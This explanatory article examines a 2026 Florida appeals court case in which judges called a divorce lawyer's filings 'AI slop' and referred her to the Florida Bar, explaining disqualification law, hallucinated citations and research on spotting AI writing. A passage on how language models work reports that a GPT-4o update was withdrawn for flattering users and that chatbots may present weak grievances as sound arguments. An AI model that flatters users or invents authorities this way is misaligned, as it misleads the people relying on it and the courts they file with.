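# The Florida "AI slop" case: a lawyer's filings, her 82-page response and the referral to the Florida Bar

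## What happened, and what do the legal terms mean?

In September 2026 a Florida appeals court told Jaclyn Soroka, a divorce lawyer, that her filings showed signs of "AI slop" and ordered her to explain herself without using AI. She filed an 82-page response. On 21 October the court referred her to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. Every Florida lawyer must belong to the Bar, which investigates and prosecutes misconduct. Soroka has denied using AI to generate court filings, and a referral is not a finding that she broke any rule.

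By September, American lawyers had been getting into trouble over AI for about three years, mostly for citing court cases that a chatbot had made up and nobody had looked up. That month the judges complained more broadly that the filings were far too long and unfocused, and that they could not make sense of some parts.

### The sequence of events

Colliander (2026), in *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp”*, gives a full account of the case for the Swedish business site Realtid, drawing on Reuters. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, quotes the September opinion at some length for the technology site Futurism. Between them they give this order of events:

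- Before September 2026: Soroka represented one party in a divorce case in Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale. She sought the disqualification of the trial judge, meaning the judge's removal because a party has reasonable grounds to fear bias. That failed, so she filed a petition asking the Fourth District Court of Appeal to step in (case 4D2026-2262).
- Mid-September 2026, no later than the 17th: a panel of three judges denied the petition and criticised her filings. They gave her ten days to explain why they should not penalise her, told her to write the answer without AI, and warned that they might refer her to the Bar.
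- 18 September: the legal news site Law.com published her denial. "I do not use artificial intelligence to generate court filings," she said.
- Between the two opinions: Soroka filed her 82-page response.
- Wednesday 21 October 2026: the same court ruled that the response missed the point and referred her to the Florida Bar.

The judges referred the lawyer to the Florida Bar about five weeks after the "slop" criticism. They had raised the possibility of a referral in September but made it only after reading her explanation, which became part of what they held against her.

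### The court and its procedures

Divorces in Florida begin in a circuit court, the higher of the state's two levels of trial court. Six district courts of appeal sit above the circuit courts, each covering its own region. The Fourth District is based in West Palm Beach and covers Broward County, Palm Beach County and four counties to the north. Its judges normally decide cases in panels of three. The panel in this case was Robert Gross, Spencer Levine and Caroline Shepherd.

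The Florida Supreme Court is the state's highest court. It takes only certain categories of case, so for most litigants the district court's decision is final. The Supreme Court matters here because it makes the rules for Florida's lawyers, and the Bar disciplines them under its authority.

Most cases reach a district court by appeal, after the trial judge has finished with them. In a petition, a lawyer asks the appellate judges for an order called a writ while the case is still going on, usually because a later appeal would come too late to repair the harm. A claim of bias suits this route because the parties could otherwise go through a whole divorce before learning that the wrong judge presided. The appellate judges work largely from the papers the petitioner gives them, so if they can't follow those papers, they have little else to go on, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

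An order to show cause tells someone to explain, by a deadline, why the court should not penalise them. This gives the person a fair chance to respond before any penalty, and the court can accept the explanation and take no further action. sunEthics' *Florida*, a running digest of the state's legal-ethics rulings, describes a 2025 family case in which a trial judge, tired of a man's constant litigation, barred him from representing himself. The Second District, a sister court of the Fourth, struck down that part of the order because the record did not show that the judge had given the man notice or a chance to be heard.

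Courts vary in what they require in the answer. In a December 2025 ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-Represented Plaintiff Files Lawsuit, Court Spots AI-Hallucinated Citations—in Defense Lawyer's Filings* (2025), the Second District had directed a lawyer to explain one apparently invented citation and two misquotations. Someone other than the lawyer signed the answer. The judges were unimpressed, and according to sunEthics they said future orders would require the lawyer's own signature. The Fourth District's ban on AI in Soroka's answer looks like a similar condition, meant to get an explanation from the lawyer personally.

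A sanction is a penalty that the court itself imposes for misconduct in a case. It can be a payment or a limit on what a person may file. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports an example from the Fourth District on 18 November 2026. A disbarred lawyer, acting for himself, had filed more than 70 documents with a circuit court since April 2025, many of them allegedly AI-generated. The panel, which didn't need any other body's agreement, ordered the clerk to reject anything further from him unless a lawyer in good standing signed it.

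In a referral, judges send a matter to the Florida Bar, which decides whether to pursue discipline. Judges can refer a lawyer without first deciding whether a violation took place. To explain why judges make referrals, Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal cites a rule of judicial conduct that requires a judge to take "appropriate action" on learning of a "substantial likelihood" that a lawyer has violated the Bar's rules.

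Florida's courts do not always distinguish a referral from a sanction this sharply. On 12 August 2026, about five weeks before the September opinion, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal imposed "the sanction of referring counsel to the Florida Bar" after considering another lawyer's answer to an order to show cause in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC*. The Second District has used the words both ways. In August 2025 it referred a lawyer to the Bar for whatever "disciplinary proceedings and sanctions" might be proper, treating sanctions as something that could follow the referral. A year later it sanctioned a lawyer over invented citations in an appeal from a judgment in favour of U.S. Bank. The summary on the case-law site law.co lists the referral among the sanctions, along with a payment to the bank for the work of answering his briefs.

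So whether the Fourth District has "sanctioned" Soroka may depend on how the word is defined. The August ruling treats a referral as a sanction. If the word means a penalty that takes effect by the court's own order, Colliander reports none in the October opinion: no fine, no payment to the other side and no limit on what Soroka may file.

### Slop and hallucination

"Slop" began as online slang for low-quality machine-made content. Applied to a court filing, it means text that appears to be machine-generated and is long and fluent but mostly irrelevant to the case. It is the judges' label, not a legal category.

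A hallucination is a case, quotation or fact that an AI system invents and presents as real. The Florida Bar warned lawyers in a January 2024 ethics opinion that generative AI can "create inaccurate answers that sound convincing", a warning that Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal (2026) quoted on 10 April. For example, according to sunEthics, the Fourth District found in March 2026 that a brief by a self-represented litigant (a person without a lawyer) cited thirteen cases that did not exist and nine real cases for propositions they did not support.

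People confuse "AI slop" with hallucinations. Rabb (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*, treats the two terms as synonyms. That usage makes the September opinion hard to understand, because the judges were not accusing Soroka of inventing law. Her office made the same point to The Volokh Conspiracy in September and added that the court had imposed no sanctions.

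The difference matters first for proof. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association* (2026), Florida's Second District Court of Appeal documented forty-six hallucinations in a lawyer's briefs in its order to show cause, according to law.co. Judges can't make a similar list when a filing's fault is that it rambles. They have to read it and form an opinion, and another reader might be more lenient.

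In March, the Fourth District expressly disregarded the thirteen nonexistent cases, but a judge can't disregard the padding in a long petition without first working out which parts are padding. The panel wrote in September that "counsel's arguments need to be comprehensible to human readers," in a passage that Wilkins quotes.

A nonexistent case is worthless as authority whether AI or a person made it up, and an unintelligible argument is no better if a person wrote it. But the term "AI slop" implies that the text came from AI, which Soroka disputes. Wilkins treats Soroka's use of AI as established. Colliander is more careful and reports that the text appeared to the judges to be AI-made.

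The September criticism was unusual but not entirely new. Mealey's *Panel Affirms $65K Attorney Fee And Costs Award* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an appellate panel in West Palm Beach complained of "nonsense" arguments and "legal double talk" in a brief, which it took as signs of AI use. The panel ordered the appellant, who was representing herself, to show cause why it should not bar her from filing without a lawyer. Soroka, by contrast, is a member of the Bar, and the September panel remarked that courts "expect more from an attorney".

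By October the two complaints were no longer clearly separate. Soroka conceded that one of her trial-court filings contained a long erroneous quotation, which she had attributed to a Fourth District decision. She blamed human error and time pressure. Colliander reports that the judges responded with a remark about lawyers who "hallucinate" quotations. Strictly, the word fits only if an AI system produced the quotation, and Soroka says a person made the mistake. Her office's September statement that the criticism did not concern false citations was accurate about the first opinion, but it does not cover everything in the second.

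### Where the case stands

The referral leaves the next decision to the Florida Bar. When Colliander wrote on 22 October, the ruling was not yet final because the court first had to deal with any motion for rehearing, a request that the same judges reconsider. Florida's appellate rules ordinarily allow 15 days for such a motion, so the deadline would have been 5 November unless the court extended it.

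The October coverage mentions no such motion and no action by the Bar. Soroka did not answer Reuters' questions about the referral, so her public position is still the one she took in September, along with what she said in her response to the court. There she said she had read, judged and checked every word she filed, and made it her own.

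## What did the court call "AI slop" in September 2026?

In its September opinion, the panel ruled that Soroka had given no adequate reason to remove the trial judge. It also criticized the way she had written her filings, using the phrase "AI slop". Her writing was relevant to the ruling because Florida's law on disqualifying judges is fairly exact about what a lawyer has to present, and the panel had to find that material in her filings.

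### Disqualifying a trial judge in Florida

*Rule 2.330. Disqualification of Trial Judges*, one of the Florida Rules of General Practice and Judicial Administration, sets out the procedure. The current version dates from 1 January 2026. Any party, including the state, can use it, but only against a county or circuit judge sitting alone. The Florida Supreme Court added the words about sitting alone in 2021 (Justia, 2021). So Soroka could use the rule against the trial judge in Broward County, but not against the three appellate judges who later criticised her.

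A party starts with a written motion to the trial judge. It has to contain:

- the specific facts and reasons for wanting the judge removed;
- the exact date on which the party or the lawyer discovered those facts, whichever of them found out first;
- the party's oath or affirmation that the facts are true;
- a separate certificate from the lawyer that the motion and the client's statements are in good faith;
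- the dates of any earlier motions to disqualify that succeeded in the same case.

The party must file the motion within a reasonable time, and no more than 20 days after discovering the facts. If the problem comes up during a hearing, the lawyer can make the motion aloud and put it in writing promptly afterwards.

The judge accused of bias decides the motion but has very little discretion under the rule. On a first motion, the judge must assume that the sworn facts are true and consider only whether they are enough to require disqualification. If they are, the judge must leave the case at once. Otherwise, the judge denies the motion as legally insufficient and may give no other reason, even if the judge thinks the allegations are false. If the judge doesn't rule within 30 days of receiving the motion, it counts as granted.

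A party who has already had one judge removed faces a stricter test for removing the second. That judge may look into whether the allegations are true, and steps aside only on concluding that he or she in fact can't be impartial. sunEthics' *Florida Judicial*, a digest of the state's rulings on judges' conduct, describes a 2025 divorce case in which a second judge went further than this rule allows. In the order refusing to step aside, the judge questioned the mental fitness and honesty of the husband's lawyer. The record did not support the remarks about mental fitness, and the Second District removed the judge.

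The test is whether the facts would give a sensible person good grounds to fear an unfair trial. The party does not have to prove that the judge is biased or that any bias affected a ruling. In February 2025 the Third District removed a judge who had discussed the merits of a child-welfare case with officials without the mother or her lawyer present. The appellate judges said it made no difference that the judge had made no rulings at that meeting.

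A party's sincere fear is not enough, however, if a reasonable person wouldn't share it. In August 2025 the Second District considered a trial judge's remark that a company's lawyer should "extricate" himself from the case. The judge had just heard that the company's claim relied on a signature which the supposed signer had sworn was not hers, and a lawyer whose client has defrauded the court may well have to withdraw. The Second District held that the remark, though it sounds hostile out of context, gave no reasonable ground for fear. It added that judges may make unflattering comments from the bench without having to leave the case.

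A judge's hostility towards a lawyer can count, as well as hostility towards the client. The Fourth District ruled for an insurer on this point in November 2024. According to sunEthics, the trial judge had rebuked the insurer's lawyer in front of the jury, which laughed, and had decided a key motion without letting the insurer respond. A Florida lawyer's complaint that a judge humiliated her is therefore a recognised kind of argument. Soroka made one, claiming that the trial judge had mocked her by mispronouncing her name, and the claim caused her trouble in October.

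If the trial judge refuses to step aside, the party can petition the district court of appeal for a writ of prohibition, an order that forbids the judge to continue with the case. This procedure is so standard that appellate judges will treat the wrong type of filing as a petition for prohibition. Sleet (2026), writing for the Second District in *Mahic v. State of Florida* in March, did this with a self-represented man's appeal against a refusal, as the Florida Supreme Court had done in 2023. The Second District then denied the petition.

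On such a petition, the appellate judges apply the same test as the trial judge and don't hear witnesses. They don't defer to the trial judge's view, because whether a set of assumed facts is enough is a question of law. A party can instead raise the point in an appeal at the end of the case, but by then it may help less. The insurer in the 2024 case waited and escaped an order to pay the other side's fees and costs, but the main judgment against it stood.

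### "Legally insufficient, frivolous, and untimely"

Wilkins quotes the panel using those words to describe Soroka's motion. Neither Wilkins nor Colliander reports the reasoning behind each word, so the public coverage offers little support for them. But the rule makes clear what each word means and what the judges would have needed to find.

The term "legally insufficient" comes from the rule. The judges had to conclude that, even if everything Soroka alleged was true, a reasonable person in her client's place would not have feared an unfair trial. They therefore did not have to determine what had happened in the Broward courtroom. An uncontroversial example comes from the First District in May 2025. A criminal defendant wanted her trial judge removed because the judge had reviewed the prosecution's applications for search warrants, which the defendant described as improper private contact.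 Even if true, this was no reason for disqualification, because judges routinely review such applications and then preside over the trials.

For comparison, the Sixth District found a motion from the state's child-welfare department sufficient in March 2025. The trial judge in that case had told the department's lawyers "I can't see a path to a victory for you", and had said of a statute that she was "just not going to abide by it". The department could support its motion by quoting her. Neither Wilkins nor Colliander reports anything comparable from Soroka's filings. Colliander describes only one ground, the mispronunciation claim. He takes it from the October opinion and does not say how the panel assessed it in September.

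"Untimely" most naturally refers to the 20-day limit. Checking this finding would require the date of discovery given in the motion and the date of filing, and the coverage gives neither. It is the most mechanical of the three findings and probably the hardest to dispute. Lateness alone would also have been enough to defeat the motion, however strong the evidence of bias. Appellate judges often give substantive reasons as well. In the "extricate" case, the Second District noted that the company's three motions were late and explained why they would have failed even if they had been on time.

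"Frivolous" is the harshest of the three words because it is a judgment on the lawyer as well as the motion. Lawyers often lose disqualification motions without having done anything wrong. A frivolous argument, however, has no reasonable basis in law or fact, and a competent lawyer should have recognised it as hopeless before filing it. In sunEthics's summaries of the warrant case and the "extricate" case, the appellate judges firmly rejected the arguments but did not call them frivolous. By using the word, the panel raised the question of whether Soroka should be held responsible for filing the motion.

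None of the three findings depends on AI. A late motion is late regardless of who wrote it, and judges assess legal sufficiency only from the alleged facts. The petition would presumably have failed even if everyone had agreed that Soroka wrote every word herself. The dispute over AI is therefore less important to her client's case than the headlines suggest, though it matters more to what the judges said about Soroka.

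### The criticism of the writing

Colliander reports complaints that the filings were excessively long, lacked focus and contained "gibberish" that appeared to be AI-generated. Wilkins adds the phrase "frivolous, scattershot arguments". These faults are not equally serious, and they are not all signs of the same problem.

A motion to disqualify can be short and focused. The lawyer has to say what the judge did, when the party found out and why it would worry a reasonable person. The child-welfare department's case rested on a few remarks made over three weeks. If a petition is much longer than that requires, the appellate judges have to search for the few facts that matter and may suspect there are none.

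However, Florida's courts look at a judge's conduct as a whole. In the insurer's case, the Fourth District relied on the cumulative effect of several incidents, including a ruling that would not have been grounds for disqualification by itself. So a lawyer who believes a judge has been unfair over many months has an honest reason to list many incidents, including minor ones. Length alone is weak evidence of abuse and even weaker evidence of AI use, since lawyers wrote overlong petitions long before chatbots existed.

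"Scattershot" is more damaging than "long" because it suggests that Soroka made many unrelated arguments in the hope that one would succeed. Someone building a cumulative case has to show how the incidents fit together, and unrelated arguments leave the reader to work that out.

"Gibberish" is a different sort of accusation, since it means that parts of the text had no recoverable meaning. The judges wrote that even an AI supercomputer "would struggle to find meaning in some of the prose". A sample paragraph could settle this criticism more easily than the others, because readers could judge for themselves whether the text was meaningless or just clumsy and overloaded with jargon. Neither Wilkins nor Colliander reproduces one, so their readers have to rely on the panel's description.

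The word also doesn't quite fit "slop", which is usually fluent. Text from a current chatbot tends to be grammatical and easy to follow sentence by sentence, even when it makes no overall point. Prose that a reader can't follow might come from careless use of AI, bad editing or a person writing in a hurry. The panel thought it was seeing AI writing, but Soroka denies using AI to generate court filings.

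The opinion goes beyond her case to a general warning. Both lawyers and people representing themselves, the judges wrote, "can easily abuse AI to crank out extensive and confounding documents". They named two groups who suffer for it. The other side in the case faces delay, annoyance and expense, because its lawyers have to read and answer whatever arrives, usually at an hourly rate. And the courts have to deal with a mass of text that is hard to find one's way through: "Abusive AI filing clogs dockets and undermines the administration of justice." (A docket is a court's list of pending cases and the filings in them.)

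The passages that Wilkins quotes contain no figures, and the three judges seem to have been writing from experience. Florida's appellate courts turn down many petitions for prohibition in a line or two, and this panel could have done the same without mentioning the quality of the writing. It criticised the prose to warn other lawyers what it would not tolerate.

Soroka's office fairly pointed out that the September criticism expressly did not concern invented law or false citations. This matters for her reputation, because many readers who see a lawyer's name next to "AI" will assume that she cited fake cases. But it does not change the panel's findings, because a motion that cites only real cases and quotes them correctly can still be late and have no reasonable basis.

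### The order to show cause

The panel ordered Soroka to explain within ten days why it should not sanction her, and to write the response without AI. She had until late September, unless the judges extended the deadline.

Colliander does not report that the court directly asked the lawyer whether she had used AI. She could have met the order's terms without discussing how she had produced the text, either by defending the motion or by admitting that it was too long and promising to do better. In October the judges still held it against her that she had avoided the subject.

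The condition about AI applied only to this response. The panel did not forbid Soroka to use AI in later filings, for this client or any other, and nothing in the coverage suggests that it considered all use of AI by lawyers improper. Its general warning was about abuse. Colliander does not report any definition of AI in the order, which could make a strict reading awkward, because the research databases and word processors that lawyers use every day now have AI functions built in. The condition was obviously meant more narrowly, to get an explanation from Soroka herself.

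Colliander mentions no page limit. The panel had just told Soroka that her writing was too long, and it may have thought the point was clear enough.

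## Why did the 82-page response lead to a referral?

The panel objected that Soroka avoided the question of AI in her response and kept defending arguments the judges had already rejected. She also defended a complaint about the trial judge that they thought she must have known was false, and she admitted that an earlier filing contained a long erroneous quotation. Colliander quotes from the response and the October opinion in Swedish translation, which conveys their meaning but not their exact wording.

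### Soroka's defence

Soroka said that she had used her own judgement. She wrote that every word she files is one she has read, assessed, checked against the source and made her own. She stood by her arguments for removing the trial judge. She admitted a mistake over the quotation, which she blamed on human error and time pressure.

A long defence was arguably a reasonable response. The panel had called her motion frivolous and told her to explain why it should not penalise her. If she believed her argument had a reasonable basis, she needed to say so, and that meant going back over it. A short apology would have conceded that point, and the penalty might depend on it. Three judges had also just accused her of writing gibberish, in an opinion that the national press covered, so she may well have wanted a full defence on file to protect her practice.

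The usual worry about AI in legal work is that a lawyer will sign text nobody has read. Soroka said she checked every word. If she did, she didn't sign unread text, whether or not she used AI.

But a lawyer could truthfully give the same assurance if the first draft came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or an old brief. The judges wrote that she did not deny using AI but avoided the question. Their remark concerns only what she told the court, since she had told Law.com in September that she had not used AI in any of her cases.

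### Why the judges said she had missed the point

The judges replied that taking responsibility does not free a lawyer from responsibility for the contents of a filing she has signed.

The September opinion had criticised the filings as too long, unfocused and in places unintelligible. Soroka's assurance that she had read and stood behind every word did little to answer that criticism, because a lawyer can do both and still leave a filing with all of those faults. In Florida, a lawyer's signature on a court filing already certifies that the lawyer has read it and believes there is good ground for it, so her assurance added little to what the panel could already presume. It also made her position worse in one respect, because she could no longer say that she had missed the bad passages.

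The judges' complaint that she had reargued her case is fair in part. A lawyer who thinks an appellate panel got the law wrong can ask it for a rehearing, whereas an order to show cause is about the lawyer's own conduct. Here the conduct in question included filing a frivolous motion, so defending her arguments was relevant to that issue, but it did not address the complaint that readers could not follow them.

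The length of Soroka's response can't have helped her. Florida's appellate rules limit the opening brief in an ordinary appeal to 13,000 words, or 50 pages if it is typewritten. Soroka took 82 pages to explain one petition, though some may have been exhibits. She may not have broken any rule by writing so much, but it did little to show that she had understood the criticism.

The judges wrote that no competent lawyer, let alone one who presents herself as board certified, should file a submission like this in an appellate court. The Florida Bar certifies specialists after an examination and a review by other lawyers and judges, so the panel was holding her to a higher standard than usual. Colliander's Swedish verb for "presents herself" can hint at pretence, but the usual phrase in American opinions, "holds herself out as", does not, so readers shouldn't take the sentence as an accusation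 that she lacks the certification.

Courts in Florida have sanctioned other lawyers who gave unrepentant answers. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* covers the lawyer whose filings contained 46 hallucinations. In a federal case that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) excerpts, the judge cited a lawyer's "refusal to take responsibility" as a reason for strong sanctions. Unusually, Soroka took full responsibility in her response but conceded very little.

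### The misspelled names

Soroka had claimed that the trial judge mocked her by mispronouncing her name. As evidence, she cited misspellings of it in a preliminary, unofficial transcript, which is a draft that no one has yet corrected or certified. Names are often misspelled in such drafts because the person or software transcribing the hearing may never have seen them written down.

She argued that because the draft misspelled her name, the judge must have mispronounced it, and must have done so to mock her.

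According to the October opinion, the draft misspelled Soroka's name nine times and the names of nine other people 61 times in total. It misspelled the name of one court-appointed participant, apparently among those nine, 24 times.

That makes 70 misspellings of ten names, and Soroka's name accounts for about 13% of them. The other nine names average just under seven each, so her total is a little above average. Without the name that has 24 errors, the remaining eight average between four and five, about half of hers. The count therefore doesn't show that her name was misspelled less than most. Nobody can compare the error rates, either, without knowing how often each name occurred, because a lawyer's name may come up constantly in a hearing and a witness's only twice.

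Even so, the misspellings don't support her claim of mockery. If the transcriber was getting ten people's names wrong, we would expect some errors in Soroka's name even if the judge pronounced it perfectly. If each misspelling instead faithfully recorded what the judge said, then the judge was mispronouncing everybody's name and had not singled Soroka out.

The count shows that the draft is useless as evidence of how the judge said her name, but it doesn't prove that the judge said it correctly. Colliander mentions neither an audio recording nor a sworn statement about the judge's tone from someone in the room, either of which would have been much better evidence.

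A weak argument about a name was serious enough for a disciplinary referral because a judge has to take the sworn facts in a first motion as true, so a lawyer willing to put forward false ones could remove a judge who had done nothing wrong. The panel had to make the same assumption in September, but in October Soroka's own conduct was in question, so the judges could compare what she had said with the transcript.

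### Did she know that the claim was false?

Soroka says she has reviewed every word. The judges reasoned that she therefore appears to concede that she knowingly made a false claim based on obvious typing errors.

That conclusion follows only if she read the transcript closely enough to see the errors in other people's names, then realised that the errors in her own name meant nothing, and knew that the judge had not mocked her.

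Her own words support the first of these fairly well. She said she checks what she files against the source, which here was the transcript. A lawyer could check the nine places where her own name appears without reading the rest as carefully, but 61 errors in other names, 24 of them in a single name, would be hard to miss.

It is less certain that she understood what the errors meant. If she already believed the judge despised her, she may have taken the misspellings of her own name as confirmation and dismissed the misspellings of other people's names as typos. That would be bad reasoning, especially for a specialist, but it would not be lying.

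The final step does not follow even if the others are right. Someone can know that a piece of evidence is worthless and still believe the claim it was meant to support. If Soroka was at the hearing, she may remember the judge getting her name wrong, and may have cited the draft because it was the only document she had. But if she was there and heard nothing wrong, she knew the claim was false even without a transcript. We can't tell from the spelling count which of these happened.

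The judges had a safer argument, which does not depend on what Soroka believed about the trial judge. Either she checked the transcript and had plain signs in front of her that it did not support her, or she did not check it and her assurance to the court was untrue. The panel may have meant little more than this, since according to Colliander it wrote only that she appears to concede the point.

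That may be enough for a referral, but to discipline a lawyer, the Bar has to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. The Florida Supreme Court has ruled for a lawyer facing a similar accusation, according to Law360's *Fla. High Court Finds No Atty Misconduct Over PACER Snafu*. He was accused of knowingly making false statements about why he had missed a client's hearing, but the justices found that he may have been "sincerely confused" about why PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, had not notified him.

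Soroka could say that she, too, was sincerely mistaken, but she has told the court how carefully she checks her work. The more careful she was, the harder it is to believe she misunderstood a draft with such obvious faults.

### The erroneous quotation

The quotation raises fewer questions of fact, because Soroka admits the error. One of her trial court filings attributed a long passage to a Fourth District decision, but the quotation was wrong. The error was potentially serious because trial judges in Broward County must follow the Fourth District's decisions. A judge who trusted the passage might have treated words the appellate court never wrote as binding law.

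Her explanation, human error under time pressure, is possible. Lawyers misquoted cases long before chatbots existed, by copying misquotations from other briefs, putting genuine quotations under the wrong case name, or letting their own notes run into the quoted text. But such mistakes can usually be traced to another decision, an old brief or the lawyer's notes. Colliander does not report that Soroka identified where the words came from, and without a source, human error is hard to verify.

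The judges replied that until AI, and until this case, they had never come across lawyers who "hallucinate" quotations that do not exist. They may have been hinting that AI produced the passage, or accepting her account for the sake of argument and remarking that she would then be the first lawyer they had known to do this unaided. Either way, they were arguing from experience, which deserves some weight, particularly for a long passage, since that is harder to explain as a typing error than a wrong word or two, but it can't show how this particular error happened.

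Soroka at least offered an explanation. Law360's *11th Circ. Refers Atty For Discipline Over Suspected AI Entries* describes a lawyer whom the federal appeals court that covers Florida referred for possible discipline after he failed to explain how several defective quotations and citations had got into his brief.

The admission is hard to reconcile with her statement to the court that she checks every word against the source. A quotation from a published decision is about the easiest thing in a filing to check, and she either did not check this one or checked it badly. Perhaps she was describing her normal practice and regards the quotation as a lapse. Even so, the panel now had an example from her own response of words she had filed without making sure they were right.

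The quotation also changed what the case was about. In September her office could correctly say that the court had not criticized her for invented law or false citations. By October she had admitted to a false quotation, which is much easier to establish than gibberish, because anyone at the Bar can look for the passage in the decision, while lawyers could argue at length about whether a paragraph makes sense.

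Florida judges also treat false authority as a particularly strong reason for a referral. Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal quotes an earlier ruling in which the judges said that when a lawyer cites imaginary authorities as law, they are "compelled to refer that lawyer to the Bar". Soroka's error was narrower. Colliander reports one erroneous quotation, in a filing to the trial court, and does not suggest that the decision itself was imaginary. The error makes her case more like the familiar AI cases, but it isn't one of them because most of the panel's criticism concerns how she argued.

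### What the October opinion ordered

The panel referred Soroka to the Florida Bar. Colliander mentions no other penalty, although the judges had asked Soroka in September why they should not sanction her and clearly disliked her answer. Her office said the court had imposed no sanctions, but it made that statement before the October opinion.

Other judges have gone further. The lawyer with the 46 hallucinations received a fine as well as a referral, according to Law360. The federal judge in the case from The Volokh Conspiracy referred the lawyer to the Bar and ordered him to pay the other side's fees and costs for answering his motion. The lawyer must also attach the sanctions order to his first filing in any case he brings in, or moves to, the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida. Four weeks after the October opinion, the Fourth District itself stopped the disbarred lawyer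 in Hill's report from filing on his own behalf.

The October opinion did not suspend Soroka or take away her licence. Colliander does not report that the panel removed her from the divorce case, restricted her use of AI in future filings or told her to correct the quotation in the trial court.

Leaving the rest to the Bar makes practical sense because the Bar can investigate in ways that an appellate panel ordinarily can't. To decide whether Soroka knew that her claim about the trial judge was false, someone would need to question her, listen to any recording of the hearing and perhaps look at her drafts.

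## Was AI used, and can a court tell?

Nobody has established publicly whether AI wrote any part of Soroka's filings. The judges thought some of the text looked AI-generated, but Soroka denies using AI to generate filings. In tests on news articles, experienced readers and the best software usually recognised AI text. Court filings are harder to judge because lawyers write formally and repetitively even without AI.

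### What the judges and Soroka have said

In September the judges said that parts of the text appeared to come from AI. The phrase "unmistakable imprint" is Wilkins's, not theirs.

Soroka's denial to Law.com covered her practice "in all matters". According to Colliander's account of the October opinion, she neither repeated that denial nor addressed the question in her response to the court.

The omission may be innocent. She may have thought that how she drafted the text didn't matter, since she was responsible for it anyway. She may also have been cautious, because a lawyer can face worse consequences for a false statement to a court than for one to a journalist. Still, the judges had used the phrase "AI slop" about her work, and they understandably expected at least a sentence about it.

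Her denial also leaves some uses of AI open. She said she does not use AI to "generate" filings, which most naturally means drafting them and doesn't clearly cover asking a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, summarise a transcript or suggest arguments. This distinction caused trouble for Heather Hersh, a Dallas lawyer whom a federal appeals court fined $2,500 over a brief with invented citations. According to Legal Newsline, she first denied using AI and then said she had used it only to clean up her prose. Nothing suggests that Soroka did the same, but anyone who investigates will need to ask her specifically about such uses.

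Neither Wilkins nor Colliander reports a finding on AI use in either opinion. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Суд во Флориде предупредил об опасности «ИИ-простыней» в юридических делах*, a news item on the Russian technology site iXBT, states that the court did not establish that Soroka used AI. The item relies on Wilkins's article, so it adds little independent support. But its statement seems right, because the only evidence the coverage mentions is the writing itself and the erroneous quotation that Soroka admitted in her response. The coverage doesn't mention drafts, computer records, detection software or a witness.

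### How a language model produces this kind of argument

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It calculates how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, an article by the law firm Rumberger, calls the results "statistically probable outputs".

Legal writing suits this method. Motions reuse the same headings, legal tests and stock phrases, so a likely next sentence tends to sound like a lawyer's. Citations have a fixed form, with two names, a volume number and a page, and a model can fill it in whether or not the case exists. Rumberger repeats a figure that the Second District cited in December 2025, from a study in which AI tools for legal research hallucinated authorities between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools in that study are at least a year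 old, and newer ones may do better.

After a chatbot learns to predict text, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. Raters often favour the longer answer because it looks more thorough, even if the extra text adds little. This training, rather than prediction, can make chatbots wordy, though developers know about the problem and try to correct for it.

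Recent evidence suggests that this later stage of training gives models recognisable habits. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested how well punctuation and formatting alone distinguish a model's text from human writing. They compared five families of models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The average score rose from 0.77 before tuning to 0.92 after it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did not measure length, so this supports the general point about habits but not the specific one about wordiness.

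Training on people's preferences can also make a model too agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company acknowledged giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. A chatbot may likewise present a lawyer's grievance as a sound legal argument. If she asks it for every reason a judge seems biased, she will probably get a long list, with the weak reasons written as confidently as the strong ones. A good human advocate also takes the client's side, but would discard most of those reasons.

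Finally, a model has no information about what happened in a particular courtroom unless someone supplies the record. Given only a rough description, it can fill the gaps with whatever is typical of such cases. Two litigators, Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer, give examples from their own practice in Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026). One opponent sued their client for breach of contract and quoted provisions that were not in the contract. Another cited a lawyer's declaration that did not exist, in a brief whose case law was real, so a check of its case citations would have found nothing wrong. These examples are illustrations rather than proof, because Swick and Ganer were describing their opponents and inferred from the documents that AI had written them.

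Poor instructions make a model's output worse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers tend to give a model input it handles badly, and that courts are now receiving confident but incorrect propositions as a result. A lawyer should be able to do much better. Current tools can read a whole transcript and search a legal database, and could probably produce a short, focused motion if a competent lawyer asked for one. Slop is therefore largely a sign of careless use, and judges are likely to notice AI only when lawyers use it badly.

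This account fits some of what the panel described in Soroka's filings, particularly the length and the scattershot arguments. It fits the "gibberish" less well, and it doesn't explain the claim about her name. A model could have made that argument only if someone had given it the transcript or told it about the misspellings. An aggrieved lawyer could also write at great length, take only her client's side and lose track of the record without using AI.

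### How well can people recognise AI writing?

The panel judged by reading, so the most relevant research is on human readers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge whether articles were human or AI-written. The human articles came from publications such as the Associated Press and National Geographic. For each one, the researchers had a model write an article with the same title and subtitle and a similar length. All nine judged a first batch of 60 articles, half of them AI-written.

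Experience using chatbots for writing made a big difference. Four of the nine readers never used chatbots or used them only for other things. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance. The five who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. The inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the experienced readers' 4.4, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

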